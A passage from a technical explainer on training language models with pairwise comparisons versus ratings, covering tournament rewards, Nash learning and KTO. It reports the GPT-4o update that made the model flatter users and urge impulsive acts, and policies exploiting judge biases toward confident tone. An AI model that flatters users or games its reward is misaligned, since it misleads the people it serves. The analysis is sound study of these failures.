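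## What does a model learn when its outputs are compared with each other?

A fixed baseline stops distinguishing outputs once nearly all of them beat it. Comparing a policy's outputs with each other avoids this problem because the standard rises as the policy improves. The policy learns to write whatever beats its other attempts at the same prompt. However, the rewards no longer depend on how good those attempts are as a group, so they don't indicate whether the policy is improving or whether any of its outputs is acceptable.

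### A random opponent from the same group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary baseline. A judge model then compares each answer in the group with it. The judge writes criteria that suit the prompt, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. An answer that outscores the baseline gets a reward of +1, and any other answer gets −1. The algorithm uses these rewards directly as advantages.

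If an answer would beat a share $w$ of the other answers in its group, its average reward over all possible opponents is $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$. A random opponent therefore gives a noisy estimate of the answer's win rate against the whole group. Using one random opponent for a group of eight takes 7 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. The noise can be large for a single prompt. The second-best answer of eight should average about 0.71, but it gets −1 whenever the best answer is the opponent.

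An unusually strong or weak opponent gives nearly every answer the same reward. To avoid this, Jia and colleagues, who use groups of 16, drop a prompt if its wins and losses differ by 10 or more. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, this rule would drop about four prompts in ten, because a randomly chosen opponent is often near the top or bottom of its group.

The model trained by comparing its outputs with each other scored 3.84 on the researchers' own writing test, up from 1.23 before training. A second model, trained with an ordinary reward model, scored 2.83. The second model wrote longer answers, averaging 1,872 units of text against 1,292 for the first, and used 417 of those units to explain how well it had met the request, against 58. Some of its answers turned into gibberish during training, yet it scored higher than the first model on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87 to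 8.29.

These results don't isolate the effect of comparing answers, because the two models also had different judges. In a second experiment, which started from a fine-tuned model, people compared 166 pairs of answers. They rated 120 pairs about equal, preferred the model trained with comparisons in 28, and preferred the one trained with the reward model in 18, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

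### Win rate over every pair

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, removed the luck of the draw by comparing every pair in a group. They trained a model that generates images from text, and the reward for image $i$ was its win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of other images that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of images in the group, which was eight in the experiments. GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages, as it would with any other reward.

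The researchers wanted to avoid what they call an illusory advantage. Reward models often give similar images almost identical ratings, and GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps. Three images rated 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as if they were rated 1, 2 and 3. The policy may then learn from differences that are only noise or bias in the reward model. In their experiments, training with one reward model made images unnaturally dark, and training with another made them oversaturated.

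Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1. But GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation, which removes the wider spread. Win rates of 0, 1/2 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do any three evenly spaced scores. If comparisons help, it must be because they put the images in a more reliable order. The order isn't always more reliable, because a distracting feature can flip a close comparison.

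Training with win rates improved the model more than training with ratings. On a test of how well images match their prompts, the model scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with the best rating-based reward, and 69.5 after training with win rates. The largest gains were in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged the test, so the policy hadn't simply learned to produce images that the test's judge scores highly. However, the model that compared images during training differed from the models that rated them, so part of the gain may come from a better judge in training.

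### Tournaments

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, from 28 pairs for eight outputs to 120 for sixteen. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to rank a group with fewer comparisons. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools such as map search and train timetables. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that different outputs get similar ratings. When a judge rated the same outputs several times, its ratings of a single output varied about as much as its ratings of different outputs.

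Their preferred method is a seeded knockout tournament. For a group of eight, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one plan by always choosing the most probable next token, and seven more with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first plan and scores both. These scores determine the seeds.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Winners advance until one plan is left.
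4. The algorithm ranks the plans by how far they got and breaks ties by average score. It then converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0.

Seeding keeps the best plans from knocking each other out early. The judge sees each pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues compared this format with several others, using groups of eight and the same training setup. The test measured how often the trained model's plans beat plans from strong commercial models:

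| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| One baseline output per group | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (plans with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with random pairing | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

With one baseline output per group, the judge compares the other plans only with the baseline, so it may miss small differences between them, which could explain the lower result. However, the test had only 250 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The improvement over the starting model is clear, but the evidence that a tournament beats a single baseline is weaker, and the difference between the seeded knockout and all pairs is negligible.

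Increasing the group size helped much more than changing the format. With the seeded knockout, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for sixteen. A larger group is more likely to contain an excellent plan for the policy to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO on ratings, and its win rate was still 16.4%. This comparison is unfair to ratings because the judge that rated outputs saw only the final answer, while the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool use, both of which the final test scored. One of the two test judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the tournament judge during training.

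### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tournament instead of seeding it. A 7-billion-parameter policy writes eight research reports for each prompt. The algorithm shuffles the reports and divides them into pairs, or into groups of four from which the judge picks two winners. A report earns a point for each round it wins, and the algorithm may repeat the tournament up to eight times with new draws.

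A single knockout of eight reports gives four reports no points, two reports 1 point, the runner-up 2, and the winner 3. The second-best report has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best one in the first round and scoring nothing. Repeating the tournament averages out some of this luck.

The researchers trained the same starting model with several kinds of reward. It scored 32.13 on a benchmark of research reports before training. These are its scores afterwards:

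| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Ratings on several criteria, combined into one score | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Ratings on several criteria, normalised separately (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 |

When trained on a single overall rating, the model lost all of the first epoch's progress in the second. Comparing all pairs prevented this, but so did GDPO, which uses only ratings. The loss may therefore have come from combining several criteria into one number. Training was also much faster with ratings, averaging about 11 hours, compared with 68 hours for three tournaments per prompt and 89 hours for all pairs.

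The advantage of tournaments is less certain than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, with one training run each, and the scores varied erratically. For knockouts between pairs, the scores after two epochs were 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8 with one, two, three, four and eight repeats. The design that scored highest after two epochs had scored lowest after one, at 41.17. The average of all ten designs after two epochs was 51.8, only about one point above GDPO and all pairs.

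Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in both training and testing, so Yang and colleagues checked for overfitting to it by having another model re-evaluate the policies from the first epoch. The four tournament designs they retested, all with groups of four, scored higher (38.6 to 43.1) than all pairs (35.5) and the best rating-based method (33.5). Both judges ranked the same two of these designs highest, but in opposite order. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the check after the second epoch, when GDPO had caught up with all pairs.

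### The same rewards for excellent and unacceptable outputs

Suppose a judge compares four outputs and ranks them consistently. The best beats all three others, the next beats two, the third beats one and the last beats none. Their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.373. GRPO turns them into these advantages:

| Output | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
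| Best | 1 | +1.34 |
| Second | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| Third | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 |

The table is the same whether the four outputs are all excellent or all unacceptable. If four answers about ice all include the false density, training makes the two best-written ones more likely. Comparisons within the group can't penalise the error because every answer contains it.

Ratings share part of this problem, because GRPO's normalisation removes the overall level of a group's ratings. But the original ratings still show that level, so a developer can notice that a group is poor and discard it or give it less weight. If a judge rates all four outputs 1 out of 10, every advantage is zero, whereas a judge who must choose a winner in each pair has to favour some outputs even when all are equally bad.

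Either format can correct a shared fault once the policy writes an output without it, but this may take a long time if such outputs are rare. If one output in a hundred avoids the fault, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an output without it.

### Letting the judge reject both outputs

A developer can give the judge a third option, "both are bad", and count it as a win for neither output. If all four outputs are unacceptable, every win rate is then zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one is acceptable, it wins all three of its comparisons and the others win none. Its advantage is +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Without the third option, the best of the three unacceptable outputs would get +0.45.

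When both outputs in a comparison are judged bad, the developer can subtract a penalty from both or count the verdict as an ordinary tie, worth half a win to each. Neither method has any effect if every output in the group is bad. The penalty, for example, lowers every reward by the same amount, so GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the mean. If only some outputs are bad, the half-wins from ties give them credit for being equally bad.

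Refusing to learn from bad groups can also keep a weak model from improving. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning and trained a model whose win rate on searches for nearby places started at 0%. By step 160 it had reached 71%. If a strict judge had rejected every early output, this model might never have started to improve. A developer could allow such rejections only later in training, or use them to flag prompts for other treatment.

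None of the four training methods above lets the judge reject both outputs, so their results don't show how well that option works. *Tournament-GRPO* has a limited substitute, an automatic check that adds 1 to the reward of every report in the required format. The tournament reward has a range of only 1, so a report in the wrong format can never score higher than one in the right format. The check doesn't assess whether the content is acceptable.

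The judge in *ArenaRL* scores each output before the algorithm converts the results into ranks. A developer could use those scores to set a minimum standard instead of asking for another verdict. Both approaches reintroduce a judgment of absolute quality, which is a problem because the judge's idea of "acceptable" may depend on the other outputs it has seen.

### Why the training reward stops showing progress

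Every comparison without a tie produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate in an all-pairs group is always 50%, whether the policy improves or deteriorates. An individual output's win rate depends on the quality of the rest of its group, so an output that beats 70% of its group late in training may be far better than one that did so at the start.

Jia and colleagues deliberately chose an opponent that changes with the policy. They considered using the best answer from an earlier group as the baseline, but decided that it would soon be too weak for the policy to learn anything from the comparison. Against opponents from the current policy, the chance of winning stays close to even, which is where a small improvement raises it the most.

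Developers therefore need a separate measure of progress. Yang and colleagues used the training reward only to check that the computation was working, and judged the policy on an outside benchmark. Jia and colleagues tracked progress with a reward model that they didn't use for training. A developer can also regularly compare the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, although the policy's win rate will eventually saturate.

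Comparing each version of a policy only with the one before it doesn't ensure overall improvement. In the earlier example, most judges prefer answer K to L, L to M, and M to K. A policy could move from K to M, from M to L, and from L back to K. Each version would beat the one before it, but the policy would end where it began.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced, looks for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an output for the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers its output. The method chooses the policy with the best result against its most dangerous opponent:

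$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself more than 50%. Game theory shows that each can guarantee exactly 50% if it may choose among its outputs at random. Voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery.

If one output beats each of the others by a majority, Nash learning produces that output every time. In the example with X, Y, P and Q, judges prefer Y to X 60% of the time, to P 70% of the time and to Q 60% of the time, so Nash learning chooses Y. Ordinary reward learning ranks outputs by their average win rate over the pool, so it chose X when P was a common enough opponent. Nash learning needs enough comparisons of each pair to estimate the win rate, but how often each pair appears beyond that doesn't affect the answer.

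When preferences form a cycle, the best policy is a mixture of outputs. If K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each by 2 to 1, the policy should write each a third of the time. Uneven margins make the shares unequal. If K beats L 90% of the time, L beats M 60% and M beats K 60%, the policy should write K and L one sixth of the time each and M two thirds of the time. K has the highest average win rate, but a policy that always wrote K would lose to M. M gets the largest share because it beats K and loses only narrowly to L.

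Maura-Rivero and colleagues see such mixtures as an advantage because they reflect real disagreement instead of favoring one answer because of chance differences in the data. Users may want varied poems, but it is harder to defend giving different answers to people who ask the same medical or legal question.

A language model can write too many outputs for anyone to solve the game directly. Halpern and colleagues explain that practical versions use self-play, in which the policy trains against outputs from current or earlier versions of itself. *Writing-Zero* comes close to this, since its average reward, $2w-1$, is the payoff against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. But a policy that only learns to beat its current self may keep cycling through K, M and L without settling on the mixture. Nash learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which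 gives the game a unique solution. Tournaments resemble the game less because they replace win probabilities with ranks or points.

### What Nash learning guarantees for users

A policy that wins half its comparisons could still serve people badly, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value this can cost. They assume that each user assigns every output a value $u$ between 0 and 1 and chooses between outputs $y$ and $z$ according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

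$$P(\text{user prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u(y)-u(z)]\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how reliably users choose the higher-value output. A user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 73% of the time when $\eta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $\eta = 5$.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy delivers. For Nash learning, they prove that

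$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the limit is 1.08, so users get at least 92% of the best achievable average value. With $\eta = 5$, the limit is 2.53 and they get at least 39%. With $\eta = 10$, they get at least 20%. The guarantee weakens as $\eta$ grows because decisive users make almost the same choices whether they care a little or a lot.

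The proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the Nash policy and $\pi^{\text{best}}$ the policy with the highest average value, which the researchers treat as one possible opponent. The Nash policy beats it at least half the time. The logistic curve is not a straight line, but for values between 0 and 1 it lies below a suitable linear function. Writing $U$ for average value, this gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi^{\text{best}}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi^*) - \ell\,U(\pi^{\text{best}})\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

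The ratio $U(\pi^{\text{best}})/U(\pi^*)$ therefore can't exceed $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the limit above.

If each user contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority of users who value one output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the remaining users slightly prefer the other outputs. They choose the size of the minority so that users split evenly on every pair. The comparisons then look the same whichever output the minority values, so no method can identify that output better than chance.

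Standard RLHF can do much worse, especially when the comparison pool differs from what the policy is able to write. The following numbers illustrate one of their constructions, with $\eta = 5$:

| Share of users | Value of S | Value of T | Value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose V makes up 99% of the comparison pool, but the starting model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps the policy from writing it more often. The policy must then choose between S and T. S beats V in 3.2% of comparisons and T beats V in 3.6%, so T gets the higher reward. Yet S beats T 71% of the time, and its average value is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for T. Nash learning chooses S because its opponent must also stay close to the starting model, so V hardly matters.

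Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparison pool matches the starting model, so the result applies most directly to developers who train on comparisons of other models' outputs.

The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any pool in which every pair can occur, and for any limit on the distance from the starting model. It covers only comparisons with other policies within that limit. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a policy flexible enough to reach the solution for each prompt, and users whose choices depend on what the outputs are really worth to them. The last assumption fails for a user who prefers the friendly answer about ice because they don't know it is wrong.

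### Near-duplicates again

Adding exact copies of an output doesn't change the Nash solution, apart from how the copies share their probability. In the example with X, Y, P and Q, a developer could add a hundred copies of P and the method would still choose Y.

Halpern and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't extend to near-duplicates, however close they are. Suppose the policy always writes Y, and someone adds a version with one better-placed comma. If 50.1% of judges prefer the new version to Y and it does as well as Y against everything else, the probability of Y falls from 1 to 0. That jump is harmless, since users get almost the same answer. Such jumps matter more when two different answers are exactly tied, because a trivial rewording of one can then take all the probability from the other.

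In methods that compare outputs within a group, even exact copies of one output can change which of two others gets the higher reward. Suppose a group of eight contains X, Y, three copies of P and three of Q. On average, Y wins 64% of its comparisons and X wins 61%. If the policy happens to produce four copies of P and two of Q instead, X wins 69% and Y wins 66%, so X gets the higher reward.

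## What does a model learn from ratings given to one output at a time?

A judge who rates outputs one at a time can give every output in a group a 1 if all of them are unacceptable. Ratings can therefore hold a policy to a standard that doesn't depend on its own outputs, as long as judges always mean the same thing by a 1. But judges' standards vary, and ratings often miss small differences between outputs. Comparisons capture more of those differences, including many that shouldn't matter.

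### From ratings to rewards

The most direct method is regression, which trains a reward model to predict the rating itself. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale each rating from 1–7 to a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and minimise

$$\big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a\big)^2$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on prompt $x$. The average of this loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating, so regression ranks outputs by how highly people rate them on average. In the earlier example with three summaries, regression would put the medium one last if readers' ratings matched their values, although it had the highest win rate. But a reader who uses only 1s and 7s has more influence on the averages than one who stays between 3 and 5, even if both feel equally strongly.

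A developer can also convert ratings into pairs, so that an answer rated 5 beats an answer rated 4, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. The conversion discards the size of the gap and every pair with equal ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that pairs made this way worked poorly in early experiments compared with preferences people stated directly.

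The crudest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It takes users one click, so chatbot companies can collect many of them, but few prompts have two labelled answers to compare.

### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced, trains a policy directly on such single labels. Like DPO, it has no separate reward model. It measures how much more probable the policy has made an output than the starting model did:

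$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then compares this quantity with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. This is the average of $r$ over the policy's own outputs. The loss for one labelled output is

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] \text{ if the label is good,} \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] \text{ if it is bad.}$$

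The loss is small when good outputs have gained more probability than the policy's typical output and bad ones have gained less. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad labels count, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are 1, the reference point is 1, and the policy has made an answer 20 times as probable, so $r$ is about 3. The loss is then 0.45 if the answer is good and 0.55 if it is bad.

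The reference point comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point but, by default, doesn't give losses extra weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend giving good labels a total weight up to one and a half times that of bad ones, except for tasks such as preventing toxic answers.

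The judge never sees the reference point, so it is not a comparison baseline. It also can't change the direction of training, because the algorithm treats $z_0$ as a fixed number at each step. A good label always pushes an output's probability up, and a bad label always pushes it down. The reference point only affects the strength of the push, which is greatest when $r$ is near $z_0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength falls to about 7% of its maximum when they are 40 apart. KTO therefore learns little from examples that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong. The examples it gets badly wrong may include mistaken labels, but also the difficult cases that the policy most needs to learn.

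Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The reference point for an answer about ice might therefore depend on the probability the policy assigns to an answer about taxes.

A model trained with KTO scored 53.5 on a test of school mathematics, compared with 40.0 for one trained with DPO on the same data. KTO without the reference point still scored 49.5, so most of its advantage on this test did not come from the reference point. Removing the reference point made almost no difference on two of the other three tests in that experiment.

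These results are weaker evidence for single labels than they seem. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels from preference pairs, calling every winner good and every loser bad. They also tried keeping only one answer per prompt, and KTO still beat DPO on the mathematics test, with 50.0. But even then, each label recorded whether the answer had beaten another one. The experiments show that the loss can learn from unpaired labels, but not how well it learns from the labels people give when they see only one answer. (Developers continue to use the method; *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to train models to answer factual questions more accurately.)

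### Thumbs-up signals and the GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

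OpenAI only partly blamed the thumbs signal. The update also changed memory and used fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. In a shorter post days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so the signal's share of the effect is unknown.

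Comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and their clicks, side-by-side preferences and product use looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Single ratings and comparisons both measured which answers users liked, and users liked the flattering ones.

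### Rating and comparing the same outputs

Bansal and colleagues tested in 2023 whether ratings and comparisons of the same outputs agree. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better answer in each pair, with ties allowed. People did the same for a smaller sample. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison:

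| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats therefore disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, the figure that Bansal and colleagues emphasize, but they seldom picked opposite winners.

Much of the disagreement between people's verdicts may not have come from the format. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the person.

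Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared answers side by side, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 with the one trained on ratings.

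The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favors models trained on the same format, but only half of this is well supported. The gap between 11.2 and 5.3 under comparisons is substantial, but the gap between 4.3 and 5.0 under ratings is much smaller than the sampling error for 553 instructions. The results fit a simpler explanation, that only the comparisons distinguished the two models.

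Later work confirms that the formats conflict, though less often. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found conflicts in 23% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, again counting a tie in only one format as a conflict. They attribute the conflicts mainly to the coarse five-point scale. Conflicts fell to 15% when they asked for ratings on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

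*HelpSteer2-Preference* found much closer agreement between people's ratings and their preferences. Annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred and by how much. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that these annotators reviewed both answers before rating either, so the ratings were already partly comparisons. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

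A model trained on helpfulness ratings from the same data scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers scored 91.5. Bansal and colleagues' claim about matching formats would predict the opposite, because RewardBench checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, which should favor models trained on comparisons.

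### A confident tone changes comparisons more than ratings

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features mislead each format. They used four language models as judges, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of varied chatbot questions, they first recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of three ways, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. It made the answer more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more polite and accommodating. The judges then evaluated the pair again. These are the shares of cases in which the rewritten answer became the preferred one:

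| Feature added to the losing answer | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering politeness | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not reliably harder to mislead. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's verdict changed in 38% of comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's in 33%.

Low flip rates partly reflect insensitivity, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would have a flip rate of zero. It is also debatable whether an answer to an open-ended question is no better when it is made more confident.

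A second set of prompts avoids both problems. Each of its 400 prompts came with three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and a program could check whether an answer had followed them. The researchers told the judges to consider only these instructions. When two answers followed all three and differed only in style, the judges should have scored them equally. They did so 85–93% of the time when rating each answer separately, but only 2–7% of the time when comparing the two directly.

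The researchers then used pairs of answers in which one followed every instruction and the other broke one, two or three. Comparisons and ratings both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate. This is stronger evidence than the flip rates, because a judge that gave every answer the same rating would have failed this test.

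### When ratings bunch together

The case against ratings is that they stop distinguishing outputs once most are good. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that language-model judges often rated the better answer in a pair above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower. The ratings were also unstable. When judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one.

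Suppose repeated ratings of an answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two answers deserve a 6 and an 8, a single rating of each puts them in the right order more than 99% of the time. If they deserve 8.6 and 8.8, it does so only 61% of the time. As a policy improves and its outputs become more alike, noise accounts for more of the difference between their ratings. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the ratings in each group, so these noisy differences produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

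Rounding ratings adds ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical ratings. In a separate test, the judge compared 3,662 pairs that it had rated equally although one answer was better by an independent measure. It picked the better answer in 78.5% of them, so it could detect differences that its ratings did not show.

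But comparisons also produce winners when there is little difference to detect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when two OpenAI models rated paired answers, the average ratings within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. The same models still picked winners when they compared the answers, and on many questions with almost no rating gap, the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

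Judging each pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the verdict reverses, removes some of these arbitrary verdicts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that a Gemma model comparing search results of known relevance changed its choice with the order in 44% of pairs, but chose the worse result in both orders in only 6%. Judging in both orders doesn't remove a bias toward confident answers, because an answer's tone is the same in either position.

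*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs matter little when the aim is to rank outputs broadly. These inconsistencies could matter more in group-relative training, where one policy produces all the outputs and many pairs are close.

### Why both findings can hold

Comparisons magnify small differences that ratings can miss, whether or not those differences matter. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus 0.3 if it sounds confident, and ratings are rounded to whole numbers. Two plain answers with qualities of 8.6 and 8.8 both get a 9, while a comparison correctly picks the second. If the first answer sounded confident, the judge's impression of it would rise to 8.9. It would still get a 9, but the comparison would now pick it over the better answer.

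Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found both effects with the same judges. On ordinary answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 68% of the time when it compared answers and 55% when it rated them. On pairs where the worse answer looked better on the surface, comparisons were right 78% of the time and ratings 83%. Four of the five judges showed this pattern. The fifth, a small Llama model, did better with ratings on both sets.

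Rounding can't be the only reason, because Jeong and colleagues calculated fractional ratings for the misleading pairs from the judge's probabilities. They suggest that seeing two answers together draws a judge's attention to superficial contrasts. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they examined, the judge correctly described the flaws in the worse answer but still chose it.

They therefore had the judge write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing the two. This raised the small Llama model's accuracy on misleading pairs from 49% to 71%, and GPT-4's from 78% to 81%. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

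Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a policy may produce more misleading outputs over time. The fact that most pairs are ordinary is therefore not enough reason for developers to use comparisons. *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* got better results from comparisons than from most kinds of ratings, but neither study tested how easily a confident tone could mislead its judge.

### Strength and tie labels

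Developers can keep comparisons and ask how large the difference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which count as strengths $m$ of 1, 2 and 3. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid, and the researchers excluded those judgments. The researchers tried two ways of using the strength:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m) \qquad\quad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

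Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The margin version requires a bigger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled version only gives the pair more weight, as if it appeared $m$ times in the data. On RewardBench, the margin version scored 91.5, no better than ignoring preference strength, while the scaled version scored 92.7.

Training on ratings first and on preferences afterwards gave the best results, with a score of 93.7 using the scaled loss. Training on ratings alone gave 93.0. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the advantage is uncertain.

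Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each label into a probability $Z$ that the first answer is better. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and a tie 0.5. The loss is

$$-Z\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

Liu and colleagues suggest giving the labels a common meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. That label then trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, while a tie trains it to give both answers the same score. The method assumes that the labels are right on average, though annotators may be poor at guessing what other people prefer. In experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate, and so did replacing some of the clear preferences with ties.

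### Learning to rate from comparisons

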